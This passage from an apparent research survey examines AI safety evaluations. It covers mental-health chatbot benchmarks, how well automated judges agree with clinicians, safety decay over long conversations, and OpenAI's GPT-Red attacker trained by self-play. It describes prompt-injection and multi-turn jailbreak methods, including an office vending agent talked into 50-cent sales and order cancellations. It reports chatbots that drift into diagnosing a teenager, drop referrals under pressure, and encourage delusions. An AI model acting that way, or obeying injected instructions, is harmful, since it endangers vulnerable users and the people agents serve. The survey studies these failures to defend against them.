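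Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to a *vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop*. The chatbot validates a suspicion, the user feels understood and shares a stranger one, the chatbot validates that too, and the belief hardens. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the data fitted a simpler explanation, in which the chatbot gets worse in any conversation with a person in crisis, whatever that person says.

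The researchers ran two experiments on 518 conversations. In each conversation, they found the first seriously concerning reply, meaning one that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale. In the first experiment, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and had the chatbot answer again. Its new reply was much safer than a fresh reply to the original message, so the chatbot was reacting to what the user said. In the second, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. This made later replies slightly safer. The next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the fifth was still 0.42 points lower.

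These experiments show that the user's words affect the chatbot, but the theory of a loop also requires the chatbot's words to make the user worse. SIM-VAIL can't test this properly because its simulated users have instructions to keep pressing, and they pressed only slightly less after a safer reply. The researchers told the reviewer that a conclusive analysis would need realistic user simulators and validated ways of scoring users' behaviour.

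SAFE-Teen's split conversations show the effect of pressure more directly. Without the teen-aware prompt, pushing back against the chatbot's limit instead of accepting it raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental health conditions and 9.7 on medication advice. When the teenager turned down outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 with it. How much the teenager disclosed made less difference on the criteria the researchers compared.

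In one conversation, a 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The chatbot says it can't diagnose anyone. The teenager presses for an answer in six consecutive messages and complains of being sent away. The chatbot first says it could be PTSD, then that it is "in the PTSD family", and finally that PTSD is likely. Each step is small, and the chatbot apologises for its caution along the way.

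Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before a reply, which gives some idea of how such failures happen. When the reasoning mentioned a risk and included every action the criterion required, 14% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't include all the required actions, 58% failed, not much better than the 66% when it missed the risk. Sometimes the chatbot deliberately skipped a step such as suggesting a counsellor, nearly always because the teenager had already refused. This let the teenager talk the chatbot out of helping, although accepting a refusal is considerate in ordinary conversation.

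### Do automated judges agree with clinicians?

All these results depend on automated judges, so each group compared its judge with human experts. For VERA-MH, three clinicians from a group of six rated each of the 90 conversations. Two of the six were psychologists and four were counsellors or family therapists, and all had at least eight years' experience. The clinicians and the researchers all worked for Spring Health, and the researchers also hold shares in the company.

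The clinicians judged whether the chatbot in each conversation detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, held a supportive conversation, and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each of these five criteria as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

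α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Three clinicians answered five questions about each of 90 conversations, which gives 1,350 pairs of ratings to compare. The ratings differed in 229 of those pairs. Randomly shuffling all the ratings would have produced about 975 disagreements. Alpha is therefore 1 − 229/975, or 0.77, which means the clinicians disagreed about 77% less often than expected by chance.

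Agreement of 0.77 is above the 0.70 threshold that Bentley and colleagues set, but below the 0.80 that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, recommended as a minimum for firm conclusions. He allowed tentative conclusions from about 0.67. Some disagreements were large. In 63 of the 229 pairs, one clinician rated the reply as best practice and the other rated it as having high potential for harm. This happens partly because a single item on the scoring form can move a reply from the best rating to the worst.

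The automated judge, GPT-4o, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating, and three other models reached between 0.77 and 0.82. Agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with individuals, because the others can outvote one person's mistakes. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as a fourth rater, the group's alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. By this measure, the judge is about as reliable as another Spring Health clinician.

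The four judges caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings where most clinicians saw high potential for harm, a weakness that the overall figure doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the most of these cases despite having the highest alpha. Agreement also varied by target. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.92 on its own conversations but only 0.71 on Gemini 3's, though each figure is based on just 30 conversations. The clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations, so favouritism isn't the only possible cause.

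Spring Health trained its raters together and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. They share an employer and its rules on managing risk, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the raters' agreement. Consistent with that concern, agreement was lower in SAFE-Teen, where ten clinicians from a variety of workplaces rated 30 conversations, again with three clinicians per conversation. Their alpha was 0.55, even though they had met to align their standards. The two projects used different criteria, so the shared employer may not explain the gap, but a random group of clinicians would probably score below Spring Health's 0.77.

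SAFE-Teen also shows why percent agreement isn't enough to evaluate a judge. Its judge matched the clinicians' majority 91% of the time, but alpha was only 0.63. Most of the 22 criteria don't apply to most conversations, so a judge can often agree with the clinicians just by marking a criterion as not applicable. Where both the judge and the majority rated an actual reply, alpha was 0.66, based on only 58 cases. Mock and colleagues had also used these conversations to revise the criteria and choose the judge, so agreement might be lower on new conversations.

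SIM-VAIL's first version relied on one psychiatrist, the study's lead author. A reviewer wrote that the conclusions were not persuasive without human validation, and the editors asked for more. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States to rate 375 exchanges. Only ten gave a specialty: six general practitioners, three non-specialist doctors and one anaesthetist. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

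Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an individual clinician, which is a fair reading. The doctors' ratings were too noisy for any judge to match closely. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41, even a judge that captured exactly what they have in common would correlate with either doctor at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. The actual judge's correlation was about three-quarters of that maximum. But the doctors' low agreement also means that they had no firm shared view of what a dangerous reply looks like, so their ratings are a weak standard for testing a judge.

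### What clinicians' approval establishes

The same 27 doctors rated the realism of the simulated users' messages at an average of 4.15 out of 5. Four in five ratings were "broadly plausible" or better. The researchers then replaced "clinically informed" with "clinically validated" throughout the study, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with the new phrase in its title. *VERA-MH* uses the same phrase. In both projects, it means that clinicians rated text written by a language model, and neither group compared its simulated users with real patients.

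The doctors each saw one message and one reply, and they knew that an AI had written the user's side. VERA-MH's clinicians read whole conversations and were less impressed. They gave the users 3.43 out of 5 for how they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.89 for how they communicated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored lowest on communication, with 2.52, and Gemini 3 highest, with 3.21. The clinicians' main complaint was that the users repeated themselves, which can't be seen in a single exchange. Spring Health has since changed the simulation so that the users remember what they have already said. The two studies used different simulators and raters, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

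VERA-MH's clinicians also rated how much risk each simulated user showed and how openly the user disclosed it, without knowing what the persona specified. Their risk ratings matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when they didn't, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than intended. Their disclosure ratings matched only 36.5% of the time. The disclosure instructions seem to have had little effect on the simulators, since the clinicians rated disclosure low 27% of the time, moderate 45% and high 27%, and an instruction with no effect would have matched between 27% and 45% of the time.

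A suicide test needs some simulated users who hide their risk, but a benchmark may list such users among its personas and still rarely produce one. SAFE-Teen addresses this by having another model check each disclosure response. If the simulated teenager has said too much or too little, the simulator can try again up to three times.

SAFE-Teen's own realism check was small. After trying seven simulators, Mock and colleagues asked four clinicians to compare the best two, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini. The clinicians read ten conversations, two for each of five pairings of scenario and chatbot, without knowing which model had played the teenager. Each model received 12 ratings. Terra got 7 "very realistic" and 5 "mostly realistic", while Mini got 4 "very realistic", 7 "mostly realistic" and 1 "mixed". If the two were equally good, a gap this large in "very realistic" ratings would still appear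 about 40% of the time. The check gives some reason to think that both models are passable, but very little reason to prefer one.

None of the three groups mixed real users' messages in with the simulated ones, so their realism scores have no baseline. Real messages might score 4.9 on SIM-VAIL's scale, or they might score 4.1 because real people often write strangely. Clinicians also may not be the best judges of realism. They know how patients talk in a consultation, but people may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a clinician. Adolescents in particular often fear that a clinician will inform their parents, as Mock and colleagues point out, but no adolescents checked the simulated teenagers.

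If clinicians approve a message as something a teenager could plausibly write, and a chatbot answers it by diagnosing the teenager, then the chatbot has a fault that its developer should fix, even if only one teenager in ten thousand would write that message. Clinicians are also the right people to decide what a safe reply should contain, even if they don't fully agree with each other.

Clinicians' approval can't show how often such failures happen. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they haven't calibrated their simulated users to real patients, and the University of Oxford warns against reading the results as estimates of how common concerning exchanges are in ordinary use. This also affects the rankings, because SIM-VAIL's overall score gives all 30 personas equal weight. A manic user counts as much as a depressed one, although depression is far more common. Grok does poorly with manic users,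 so its scores would probably look somewhat better if the weights matched the actual mix of users. To set those weights, a developer would need to know who uses the chatbot, which clinicians can't tell from their experience with patients.

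## Experiments on what longer conversations reveal

In SIM-VAIL, the chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. Other researchers have varied the number of turns, and most find more harm in longer conversations. This may be because a longer conversation gives the target more chances to fail, even if each reply is as safe as the last. The target may also become more compliant as the conversation continues, granting a request at turn seven that it would have refused at turn one.

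If targets weaken as a conversation goes on, a developer could reduce the risk by ending long conversations or repeating the safety instructions partway through. If only the number of chances matters, ending a conversation would do little good, because the user could start a new one and the risk on each turn would be the same.

### More turns mean more chances

The arithmetic is the same as for an attempt budget, with turns in one conversation instead of separate tries. If every reply has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply after K turns is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With a risk of 10% per turn, that share is 27% after three turns, 41% after five and 52% after seven, even though the chatbot's safeguards have not weakened during the conversation.

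This is enough to reproduce one widely reported rise in failure rates. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) used *SAGE*, a Microsoft framework for safety testing, to run 6,300 conversations with seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. Each model served as a general chatbot, a financial adviser and a medical adviser. The simulator, Mistral 7B, steered the conversation towards sexual content, misinformation or violence for up to five, six or seven turns. GPT-4o judged whether any reply had broken the harm policy. The failure rate was 5.7% with a limit of five turns, 6.7% with six and 7.9% with seven, and the researchers concluded that safety declines steadily as conversations get longer.

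A constant risk of 1.17% per turn would produce 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%. The observed totals are therefore no evidence that the targets weakened, and Jindal and colleagues mention that longer conversations may simply offer more opportunities.

The close fit doesn't prove that the risk was constant, either. Three neighbouring lengths provide little evidence about the first four turns. The simulator also has access to the current turn number and the number of turns remaining, and it starts gently and presses harder towards the end. When the researchers sent their opening questions directly to the targets, without a simulator to soften them, 3.4% of the replies were harmful. If every turn had been that risky, about 19% of six-turn conversations would have failed.

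The simulated user's personality mattered about as much as two extra turns. SAGE gives its simulated users 32 personalities, one for each combination of high and low scores on five standard traits. Outgoing users got harmful replies in 7.5% of conversations and reserved ones in 5.9%. The rate was highest, at 13.3%, for users who scored high on all five traits, and lowest for users who were outgoing but scored low on the other four. The researchers think the users in the lowest group were so blunt that the target chatbots detected their intent. Each personality was tested with only about 28 opening questions, so the highest of the 32 rates probably overstates the effect.

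### Where conversations first go wrong

*CompanionSafe* covers a wider range of lengths. It ran each of 1,300 generated scenarios, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, separately at one, three, five and seven turns. Ten models played the companion. On average, 9.8% of the one-turn dialogues were unsafe, rising to 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the dialogues, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 390.

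If the risk were 9.8% at every turn, 51% of the seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe, but 28% were. Part of this gap comes from averaging weak models with strong ones, but doing the calculation for each model and then averaging still gives 44%. Only MiniMax-M3 did worse at seven turns than its one-turn rate predicts (18.5% against 17.0%), and chance could easily explain the difference.

However, the one-turn dialogues are a poor baseline for the seven-turn ones. The judge also marked where each unsafe dialogue first went wrong, and only 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues went wrong in the first reply. That is 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues, less than half the rate in one-turn dialogues. The simulator may open more gently when it has seven turns, or the judge may overlook an early lapse when a later one is more obvious.

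It is better to calculate the risk within the seven-turn dialogues. The published shares of first failures give these approximate figures:

| Turns | Dialogues still safe beforehand | Dialogues that first fail here | Risk per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 95.4% | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 84.1% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 76.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Statisticians call the last column the *hazard*, h(t), which is the probability of a first failure at turn t among conversations with no failure before it. The share of conversations still free of failure after turn t is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same measure for conversations in which users try to talk a model out of a correct factual answer over eight rounds.

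In the companion dialogues, the hazard rises slightly after the first turn and then falls by half. The targets may have become more careful, but the hazard could also fall because the riskier scenarios fail early and drop out. Suppose half the scenarios carry a 20% risk of failure on every turn and the other half carry none. The overall hazard starts at 10% and drops to about 4% by turn seven, even though no target has changed, because most of the risky scenarios have already failed and the safe ones remain.

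A model's failure rate can vary widely between scenarios. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate of the ten models, 3.8% across the four lengths, but it failed 27% of the scenarios about infidelity, in which the companion expresses attachment to someone else. These scenarios account for more than half of Luna's failures.

A rising hazard is therefore more informative than a falling one. Conversations that survive the early turns should be the safer ones, so a clear rise among them means something has got worse. A flat or falling hazard could still hide some weakening. The hazard's shape also varies by model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harmless test in which a model must keep waiting and not eat. GPT-4o mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's peaked in the first few minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B's peaked early and rose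 again near the end.

### Replies late in a conversation

Another way to correct for the extra chances to fail in a longer conversation is to score the replies at each position separately. If the risk per reply is constant, the share of safe replies should be the same at every position. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that this share dropped sharply as conversations went on in three open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

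The researchers used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for help building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a persistent attacker, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply. In the short version of the experiment, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the researchers scored every branch up to the target's sixth reply. In the long version, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, up to the target's 51st reply. They describe these as 101 turns deep because they count each message separately.

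| Model | Request | 1st reply safe | 6th reply safe | 51st reply safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 16 to 23 more over the next 45 replies. A test of six or seven turns would therefore have caught most of the decline.

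Extra chances can't explain these figures, but the figures don't show that a target becomes easier to persuade while it is still refusing. The conversations continue after an unsafe reply, and a target that has begun to help may keep helping. If the risk of a first failure were a constant 10% per reply, and every reply after that failure were unsafe, the share of safe replies at the sixth position would be 53%, well within the observed range. By the 51st it would be below 1%, so the real targets must sometimes have gone back to refusing, or the conversations that survived must have been harder to break.

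Other experiments confirm that failures persist. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, models that broke a requirement in their first reply broke it again about 68% of the time on each of the next three turns. This persistence is a weakness, particularly when the chatbot has begun to support a user's delusion. It matters less when the first harmful reply already contains everything an attacker wanted. Salmani and Lewis could separate first failures from repeated ones by reporting how often the first unsafe reply came at each turn.

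The researchers checked whether the attacker simply became more blatant. According to the classifier, the attacker's messages generally became safer over time while the target's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation affects the target, though the attacker may still be pursuing the original request through hints in messages that look harmless. The researchers also acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence the classifier, and no person checked its labels. Because the 15,000 long conversations covered only two requests, they can't show how common the pattern is.

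### The same goal in smaller steps

In longer conversations, the requests themselves often change. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, compared asking for everything in a single message with pursuing the same harmful goal over several messages. In the longer version, a simulator followed a plan of about four steps and adapted each message to the target's last reply. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, takes most of its goals from older collections of harmful requests. The comparison used 132 of the benchmark's goals, with Qwen3-14B as the simulator and the classifier WildGuard as the judge.

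| Target | Harmful with one request | Harmful over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 14.4% |

These increases are far larger than a constant risk would produce. Four chances at 9.8% would produce a failure in about 34% of Llama's conversations, and four at 0.8% would produce one in 3% of Qwen's. But the results don't show that the targets' resistance weakened, because each step looks less harmful than the whole goal. A target might answer the fourth message just as readily in a new chat. To find out, the researchers would have to send the later messages in new chats, with only the facts needed to understand them.

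The gap is probably larger than it would be for a random set of harmful goals. Guo and colleagues kept only goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, rewrote many that didn't, and discarded a quarter of the original malicious requests. This makes sense for studying attacks that need a conversation, but it selects the goals for which a conversation helps most.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, found a clear rise in the hazard itself. They wrote 500 three-turn dialogues in which a seriously ill user says they intend to treat themselves and asks for medication. The user then asks twice more in other ways, for example by posing a hypothetical or asking what doctors usually prescribe. All eight targets received the same user messages, but each target's own replies stayed in its conversation. This design falls between a static and a dynamic test, and it prevents the simulator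 from pressing one target harder than another.

The first reply was unsafe in 26% of the 4,000 conversations. When the first reply was safe, the second was unsafe 54% of the time. When the first two were safe, the third was unsafe 17% of the time. The rate of unsafe replies doubled at the second turn even though the conversations most likely to fail had already dropped out, so constant risk can't explain the increase. Errors by the judge are also unlikely to explain it, since its labels matched those of two doctors 94% of the time.

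The second message was also a different question from the first. A question about what doctors prescribe is harmless on its own, and a chatbot should answer it. Here it was dangerous because the user had just announced a plan to treat a serious illness without a doctor. The targets may have lost track of that plan, or they may have treated the new wording as a new situation. Testing with single questions can't reveal either failure, but neither would mean that a target becomes unsafe merely because a conversation is long. In about a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply, the third reply was safe.

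### Keeping the request the same

The cleanest design is to send the same request after different conversations. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment with 60 requests and nine models. Each model received a request either at the start of a chat or after one earlier turn. When the earlier turn was a harmless question that the model had answered, all nine models became less likely to comply. When the earlier turn was an unrelated request that the model had refused, seven of the nine became less likely to comply.

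The models were more compliant just after refusing a larger version of the same request than after either of the other openings. An earlier turn can therefore make a target more or less careful, depending on the turn's content. Results from one earlier turn are weak evidence about the effect of fifty, but researchers could use the same method with longer histories.

Researchers can also edit the conversation history. SIM-VAIL replaced concerning chatbot replies with safer ones, and the replies that followed improved slightly. This suggests that a chatbot's earlier replies have some influence on what it writes next.

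A third approach is to measure what changes inside the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. In one conversation, a user insisted that the model Qwen 3 32B was conscious. The model hedged at first, but its internal activity moved away from the assistant pattern, and it eventually encouraged the user's delusion, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. When the researchers limited this movement and ran the conversation again, the model no longer supported the delusion. This is direct evidence that the model weakened during this conversation, because the intervention changed the model and not the number of turns, but it is only one example with one open-weight model.

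### How far the results apply to current models

The largest effects of length come from small or old models. Salmani and Lewis tested open-weight models with between 3 billion and 26 billion parameters, HarmAmp's most vulnerable target has 8 billion, and SAGE's targets date from 2023 and 2024. In *CompanionSafe*, failure rates rose much less for some newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 1.2% at one turn to 5.4% at seven, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 3.5% to 8.1%. Neither rate changed much after the fifth turn. The rate for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, rose from 23% to 58%.

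Some larger commercial models did badly on the medication dialogues. All eight models that Jamil and Schmitt tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, sometimes gave unsafe guidance after a safe first reply. Grok 4.3 did so in 24% of the conversations that began safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 96%. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the rates may differ for users who have it on.

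In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 proprietary models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that none resisted every multi-turn attack and that several leading models failed far more often under these attacks than under single prompts, though three Amazon models did better. The single-prompt and multi-turn tests used different attacks, so neither result isolates the effect of conversation length.

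None of these experiments includes OpenAI's GPT-6 family. SAFE-Teen tests a GPT-6 model but doesn't systematically vary conversation length. Current models probably still fail more often over a conversation than on a single question, since every extra turn is another chance to fail, but how much they weaken is unknown.

The results also depend on which model simulates the user. On a sample of 130 scenarios and three targets, *CompanionSafe* found an average failure rate of 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. This difference is about as large as that between one turn and seven in the main experiment. The choice of simulator also changed which target looked safer. GPT-5.6 Luna had fewer failures than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played the user, but slightly more when Luna did. The designers chose Gemini for the main experiment because it exposed the most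 failures. A weaker simulator could have made the ten companions look much safer at every conversation length, and a skilled human attacker might have made them look worse.

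## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against the models it tests

In *CompanionSafe*, changing the model that played the user more than tripled the average failure rate, so a developer looking for the worst failures needs a strong attacker. A prompted attacker, which is only given instructions to play the part, can adapt within a conversation but doesn't get better from one conversation to the next. Training improves an attacker across conversations by adjusting the model after each attempt to make successful tactics more likely.

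Perez and colleagues trained an attacker in 2022 against a target that never changed. In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger project in which the targets learn too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a copy of GPT-5.5 to attack other OpenAI models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which they say makes it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to test new models and to write hostile examples for their training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, so outsiders can't run it on other companies' models.

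GPT-Red specialises in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. In an indirect injection, the text comes from a third party. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the week's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send a private file to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules, as Dana did when she tried to get round the shop's refund limit. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on *content-policy jailbreaks*, in which a user asks for help that the model should refuse to give anyone.

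### One round of training

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by *self-play*, in which an attacker and its targets compete and learn at the same time. Wallace and colleagues call the targets defenders. With the email summary as the example, one round runs like this:

1. The training software picks a scenario and a defender. Here the scenario is an agent with an inbox and a user who wants a summary.
2. The software chooses the one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of a single email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send away a simulated private file. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original email.
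3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits one final version, and the software discards the practice attempts.
4. The software checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software puts the final attack into the email, and the defender continues its work from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the agent does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
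7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish the summary because it could otherwise avoid every attack by refusing to read email. The validity check stops the attacker from cheating too. A real outsider can send an email but can't change how the agent's email software works, so the defender would learn nothing useful from an attack that depended on such a change. The check rejects these attacks, along with any that are too long or don't fit the format of the text they replace.

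After a practice attempt, GPT-Red often receives the probability of each word in the defender's output, an advantage few outsiders would have. These probabilities can show that a failed attack nearly succeeded.

In smaller experiments on direct injection, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist a tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker used blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions early in training and more elaborate deceptions later. The researchers also compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could practise on the defender, and a self-play attacker. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant on tests they hadn't trained on.

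### Why the defenders vary

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The 2022 attacker had narrowed in the same way, and Perez and colleagues used a training penalty to limit this. It happens because, once one attack works, the reward does not favor finding a second.

OpenAI instead varied the defenders. If one defender resists fake commands and another resists emotional appeals, neither trick works on both, so the attacker does better by probing each defender for its weakness. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then trying each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

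Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helped. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating it, but did worse against others and were more likely to repeat themselves.

The evidence that the finished GPT-Red produces varied attacks is weaker. It comes from the researchers' own reading of those attacks, and they report no measure of variety like the one Perez and colleagues used.

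### Learning from failed attempts

Wallace and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from practising on the defender, separately from the effect of training. They gave a prompted model without the usual safety refusals the same number of queries under two conditions. It either made each attempt independently or made them in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. A test case counted as a success if any attempt worked. The attacker succeeded more often when it worked in sequence, and the advantage over independent attempts grew with the number of queries.

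A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 2% chance of success. If that chance stays the same, ten independent attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise its next chance by two percentage points, the tenth attempt has a 20% chance, and the chance of at least one success in ten is 69%. A limit of ten attempts is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also says whether the attacker could learn between them.

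Training added to this advantage. With the same number of queries, GPT-Red succeeded more often than a prompted GPT-5.5, and it also tended to use more queries. OpenAI also gave both models ten tasks that required tricking a coding agent into leaking data, and let them carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

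### Where GPT-Red beat people

The best-known result comes from scenarios in a 2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection. The researchers replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI figures cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026).

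Some of that lead comes from testing attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the defender. GPT-5.1 was also fairly easy to attack, because OpenAI didn't start training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors until GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, and that people may find kinds of attack it would never try.

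GPT-Red also worked outside a benchmark. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which takes orders from staff over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

None of these results concerns a long chat with a user who wants forbidden help. In a typical indirect injection, the attacker places one piece of text where an agent will read it. Unlike the simulated users in earlier sections, the attacker doesn't have to build trust, respond to a refusal or stay believably in character for ten turns.

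OpenAI included jailbreaks in the training, some in a single message and some over several turns. In the longer ones, the attacker steers an innocent conversation towards a harmful request. The judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it. The software rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and request only a translation or a similar change, since the answer would give the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that a real user wouldn't plausibly have.

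GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues list both as areas for further work. They report "non-trivial" success in every setting, but their detailed comparisons with people and with GPT-5.5 all concern prompt injection. The published results don't establish whether GPT-Red is also an excellent simulated user.

### Why some attackers must stay out of training

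OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 may have learned either to ignore hostile instructions in general or to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. In the second case, an attacker that uses different patterns could still succeed.

To tell these apart, a developer can keep some material out of training and use it only for testing. Wallace and colleagues did this in several ways. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole sets of scenarios, including every task in which an agent writes code. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every set and 89% in the best one. The attacks were unusually strong, so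 these rates don't represent ordinary use, but they are far below what a reader might expect from the "less than 4%" figure.

All those attacks came from GPT-Red. A stricter test uses a *held-out attacker*, one whose attacks the developer has never used in training. Entrants in the 2025 competition come close to this, and none of their attacks worked on GPT-5.6. But they had already written those attacks, so they had no chance to adapt to the new model.

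OpenAI used held-out attackers more systematically in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The static jailbreak test is a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, and a held-out attacker wrote half of those in each subject. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, it reports rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

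The comparison with older models favors the new model. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to score lower, since the attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier models. A new model that was no more robust overall, but had different weaknesses, would also score higher on these prompts. A held-out attacker doesn't solve this problem if it also practised on the older models. An attacker that can adapt to the new model gives a fairer comparison.

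### Surviving every attempt

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests use such attackers. The simulated user probes the target, responds to its answers and changes strategy over several turns. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises. A judge scores whether the target's replies would meaningfully help someone do harm.

The result is a *worst-case defender success rate*. With an attempt budget of n, the target succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attacks. If every attack has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the target's chance of surviving all of them is:

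S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A target that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of resisting one attempt but only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of resisting 100.

| Failure rate per attempt | Survives 1 attempt | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This is a sensible way to score attacks by a malicious user, who can start a new chat after every refusal and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI's mental health tests average scores over messages, so a model can score very well even if a patient attacker would eventually get past its safeguards.

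Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. If a target fails 1% of attempts because it always gives way on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest, it will survive on 99% of goals however large the budget. An attacker that learns from its failures will do better than the formula predicts. The whole curve is therefore more informative than a single point, and OpenAI plots the rate against the budget.

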